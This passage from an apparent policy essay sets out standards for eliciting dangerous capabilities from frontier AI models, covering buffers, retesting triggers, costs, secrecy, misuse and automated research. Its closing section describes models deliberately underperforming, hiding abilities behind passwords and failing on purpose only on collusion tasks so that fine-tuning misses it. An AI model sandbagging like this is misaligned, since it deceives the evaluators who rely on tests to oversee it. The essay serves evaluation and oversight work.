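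| Safety buffer | Depends on the score used | If wide enough | If published | Yes | No |
| No fixed standard | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Only what it discloses | Yes | No |

Attacker matching has the right aim for misuse, but a developer can weaken the test by assuming a poorer attacker. If the developer halved the criminal group's assumed budget, the score might fall from 44 to 40, and few outsiders could show that the new assumption was wrong.

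Best available effort guards better against weak testing, because existing tools determine how thorough testing must be, whatever the developer thinks of its attackers. However, it has no natural limit on cost, and it accounts only for the tools that exist on the day of the test.

Forecasts and buffers extend a result into the future with almost no extra work, but they depend on the starting score being right. Adding 15 to the basic scaffold's 30 gives a falsely reassuring 45, which is 21 tasks short of what the company's staff can already get. If a developer combines a buffer with a strong rule about effort, each covers much of what the other leaves out.

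A developer can still run a good test under a framework with no fixed standard, and full disclosure would let outsiders see that the test was good. But a weak test counts against the developer only if a reader notices and the developer cares.

### The combined standard

The most defensible standard combines three requirements. Evaluators put at least as much effort into elicitation as the most capable actor in the threat model would, or as the company's own staff do when they use the model most intensively, whichever is greater. They add a stated buffer to the result before comparing it with the threshold. They also test again whenever an event on a fixed list occurs.

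METR's example framework comes close to this. It keeps the EU code's two minimums (potential misusers and expected use) and requires evaluators to find the upper limit of "current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities". Evaluators let agents run until performance starts to level off or the run costs as much as a skilled human would charge. The framework shows that such a standard can be written down, but not that METR thinks it is enough. METR wrote it as an illustration, and adds in the November 2025 revision that it doesn't consider the framework state of the art, or what it would recommend if no regulation required it.

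Evaluators also need to know when they have matched the company's effort well enough to stop. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) offer a workable rule. Evaluators practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final test. They work through the causes of failure on the practice tasks, and may stop once they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and don't expect another team to improve it significantly. Ideally, another team later tries to improve it. METR called these guidelines reasoned guesses and hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them, but a reviewer with the transcripts could check most of the steps.

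Developers should explain the size of the buffer. In the example, 10 of the 15 tasks come from the forecast and five are an allowance for what the evaluators missed. The allowance can be based on past errors, as METR suggests. METR's example also widens the safety margin when a developer can't find qualified outside evaluators, and the same principle would work for weak elicitation. Suppose the evaluators never run the internal system and stop at 52 tasks. The rule could require them to add the largest gain that any earlier model got from such a system, say 18 tasks, as well as the usual buffer. Their total would be 85, compared with 81 if they had run the system, so the developer would gain nothing by skipping that work.

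METR lists occasions for retesting that a developer can hardly overlook. A model is retested at every doubling of effective compute, at each new phase of post-training, and before new teams get access to it, it gets new tools or it runs significant internal operations. Lighter tests are enough on most of these occasions. The November 2025 revision adds a full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. The listed occasions are mostly the developer's own actions, so the list should also include the publication of a scaffold that raises the score on a sample of the tasks by more than the buffer allows.

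Under this standard, the invented model's 66 tasks exceed the threshold of 60 even without a buffer, so the developer has to restrict what its agents can do inside the company. The developer can use the same test results to decide separately whether it also needs safeguards against outside misuse.

### Objections and replies

Developers will probably object first to the cost. If one attempt at one task with the internal system costs $5,000, all 100 tasks would cost $500,000, which is within the few million dollars that METR had in mind. Evaluators can usually spend less. In the example, the public scaffold's score of 52 has already passed the alert threshold, so the developer must respond however many more tasks the internal system solves. To find out whether the model has reached 60, the developer can run the internal system on only the 48 unsolved tasks and stop after eight successes. If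 the system can solve 14 of the 48 and the evaluators take them in random order, the eighth success will come after about 26 tasks, at a cost of about $130,000.

Testing costs the most for models that look safe. If the public scaffold solved only 20 tasks, evaluators might have to try the other 80 with the internal system, at a cost of $400,000. The money is well spent, because mistakenly finding a dangerous model safe leaves it without safeguards. Labour is harder to economise on, and METR calls its own elicitation procedure labour-intensive.

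Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the developer's best system may also be its most valuable trade secret. But the developer can keep the system private, publish the score, the number of agents and the token budget, and let somebody it trusts confirm that staff have nothing better. METR's example framework includes useful questions for this check. It calls for evaluators to find out whether the model has large abilities that can be reached only by methods nobody has shared with them, and whether an undisclosed innovation, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies of the model, would substantially change the result.

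*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to protect secrets when outside evaluators work inside a company, as OpenAI agreed to let them do in November. The developer could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. The evaluators would keep editorial control of their public report and say whether any redaction affects its conclusions. Two shorter assessments came first. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, a team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but couldn't query the model involved.

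The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such assessments, but the companies' written frameworks are less firm. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues also recommend starting with monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment, a list that would have to be extended to include dangerous-capability tests.

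Critics can also object that a buffer of 15 tasks is false precision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that numerical estimates often come from expert opinion instead of historical data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability, which is the underlying problem. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers such critics by treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. Outsiders can check those margins only if the developer states their size.

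A stated number can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because it commits the developer to a decision before the result is known, and a retest can show that it was too small. But the critics are right that "below the threshold" under the combined standard means only that nobody with tools like the company's is likely to get the dangerous ability out of the model before the next test. The model may still have the ability, as the Naptime result shows.

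A developer worried about delay can apply stricter controls without waiting for a clear result, as OpenAI did with Astra. Only a developer that wants to do without safeguards has to finish eliciting the model's capabilities. Some developers would rather relax the standard to keep up with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if developers set thresholds by considering only the risk each model adds to what is already available, total risk can rise gradually through "risk creep". Elicitation effort could decline in the same way if each company tests a little less than the last one did.

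Developers also have a practical reason for wanting flexibility. According to the Frontier Model Forum, real assessments often combine several kinds of evaluation and run them in parallel, so a fixed sequence of tests wouldn't suit every model. The combined standard sets the effort required without prescribing a sequence.

### Misuse

For misuse, evaluators need to elicit as much capability as the strongest outsider in the threat model could before the next test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding elicitation". Whether the evaluators' result can be trusted depends mostly on how their labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people, and more skill per person, than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the contractors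 can download it too, so they stay ahead as long as they keep testing.

Such a team should also use the company's internal system, even if criminals don't have it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that they may need an advantage attackers lack, such as a model without safety training. A private scaffold is another such advantage. With it, evaluators can also see early what outsiders may have next year. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the model and the tools, so a finding that depends on it also depends on good security.

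The developer can then justify a score lower than the internal one by removing tools and explaining for each why no attacker in the threat model could obtain or rebuild it before the next test. In the example, this would lower the score from 66 to the criminal group's 44, or 59 with the buffer, one task below the threshold. A careful reviewer should still refuse to clear the model, since chance can easily move a score of 44 by five tasks in either direction. If the criminal group could solve only 30 tasks, the total with the buffer would be 45, and the developer could reasonably release the model without extra protection against misuse while still restricting its own agents.

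This reasoning does not hold for published weights because, as Redwood Research points out, a team probably can't stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

### Automated research

For automated AI research, elicitation should match what the developer's own staff could get from the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that staff use of a model also lacks the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix visible problems.

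METR's example threshold shows why developers need both testing and observation. A model reaches the threshold if it completes, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers' work more than twice as fast. Evaluators can test the first condition, but they need the system that staff use. If a model completes 38% of such projects with a public scaffold and 55% with the staff system, it is over the threshold, and an evaluator using only the public scaffold would miss this. Developers can observe the second condition in their researchers' work. They should count whichever result is higher, because tests can miss a speed-up that comes from people and models working together, and observation can miss abilities that nobody has used.

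The cost objection is weak in this case because staff already use the model on real projects. The developer can log some of that work as evidence and pay only for the analysis. The model may also speed up the work on its own tools, which is a more awkward problem. If research runs at twice the old pace, a buffer meant to cover six months of progress lasts about three. Retesting after each doubling of effective compute, or before staff give the model new tools, adjusts to the faster pace, unlike retesting on fixed dates.

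### Misalignment

For misalignment, the relevant actor is the model. Tests need to give it the tools and permissions it has in internal use, but more human effort at elicitation helps only if the model tries to do the task. Redwood Research treats elicitation for misalignment as a separate kind, meant to bound what a model might do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't.

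Fine-tuning is the best method available, and it should be compulsory for addressing the risk that a model hides an ability. *The Elicitation Game* tested methods on models built to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Some had also been put through circuit-breaking, a technique that made them harder to unlock. Many methods recovered hidden knowledge about weapons in multiple-choice tests, especially in combination. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked on the hardened models. A developer that relied on prompts and a good scaffold would have concluded that those models couldn't program. However, these models were deliberately built to hide abilities, and a model that does so without being designed to might do it differently.

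Fine-tuning can also fail. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model does badly on purpose only when asked to collude with another model, and that task is one of the five used for testing, the training won't address the deliberate failure. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning requires examples, which may not exist. If a model has discovered a new type of security flaw, its developer has no examples of that flaw with which to bring out the ability.

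Redwood Research gives some reasons for optimism. If a model deliberately underperforms on a few tasks, those results may stand out against its others, and if it does so on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. Redwood also judged that models at the time could barely reason about such a strategy, but models have become far more capable since, so developers can no longer assume this.

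A buffer is of little use when the model may have deliberately scored low, so the combined standard meets the criteria only partly here. Barnett and Thiergart suggest using evaluations more modestly, to mark the latest point at which a developer must act. A developer can do this by judging a model on its best performance at comparable tasks where it has less reason to hold back. The invented model solved 66 hacking tasks with the company's internal system. Its developer should therefore assume that the same agents could break into the company's own network, and set their permissions accordingly, even if they fail whenever someone tests them on it.
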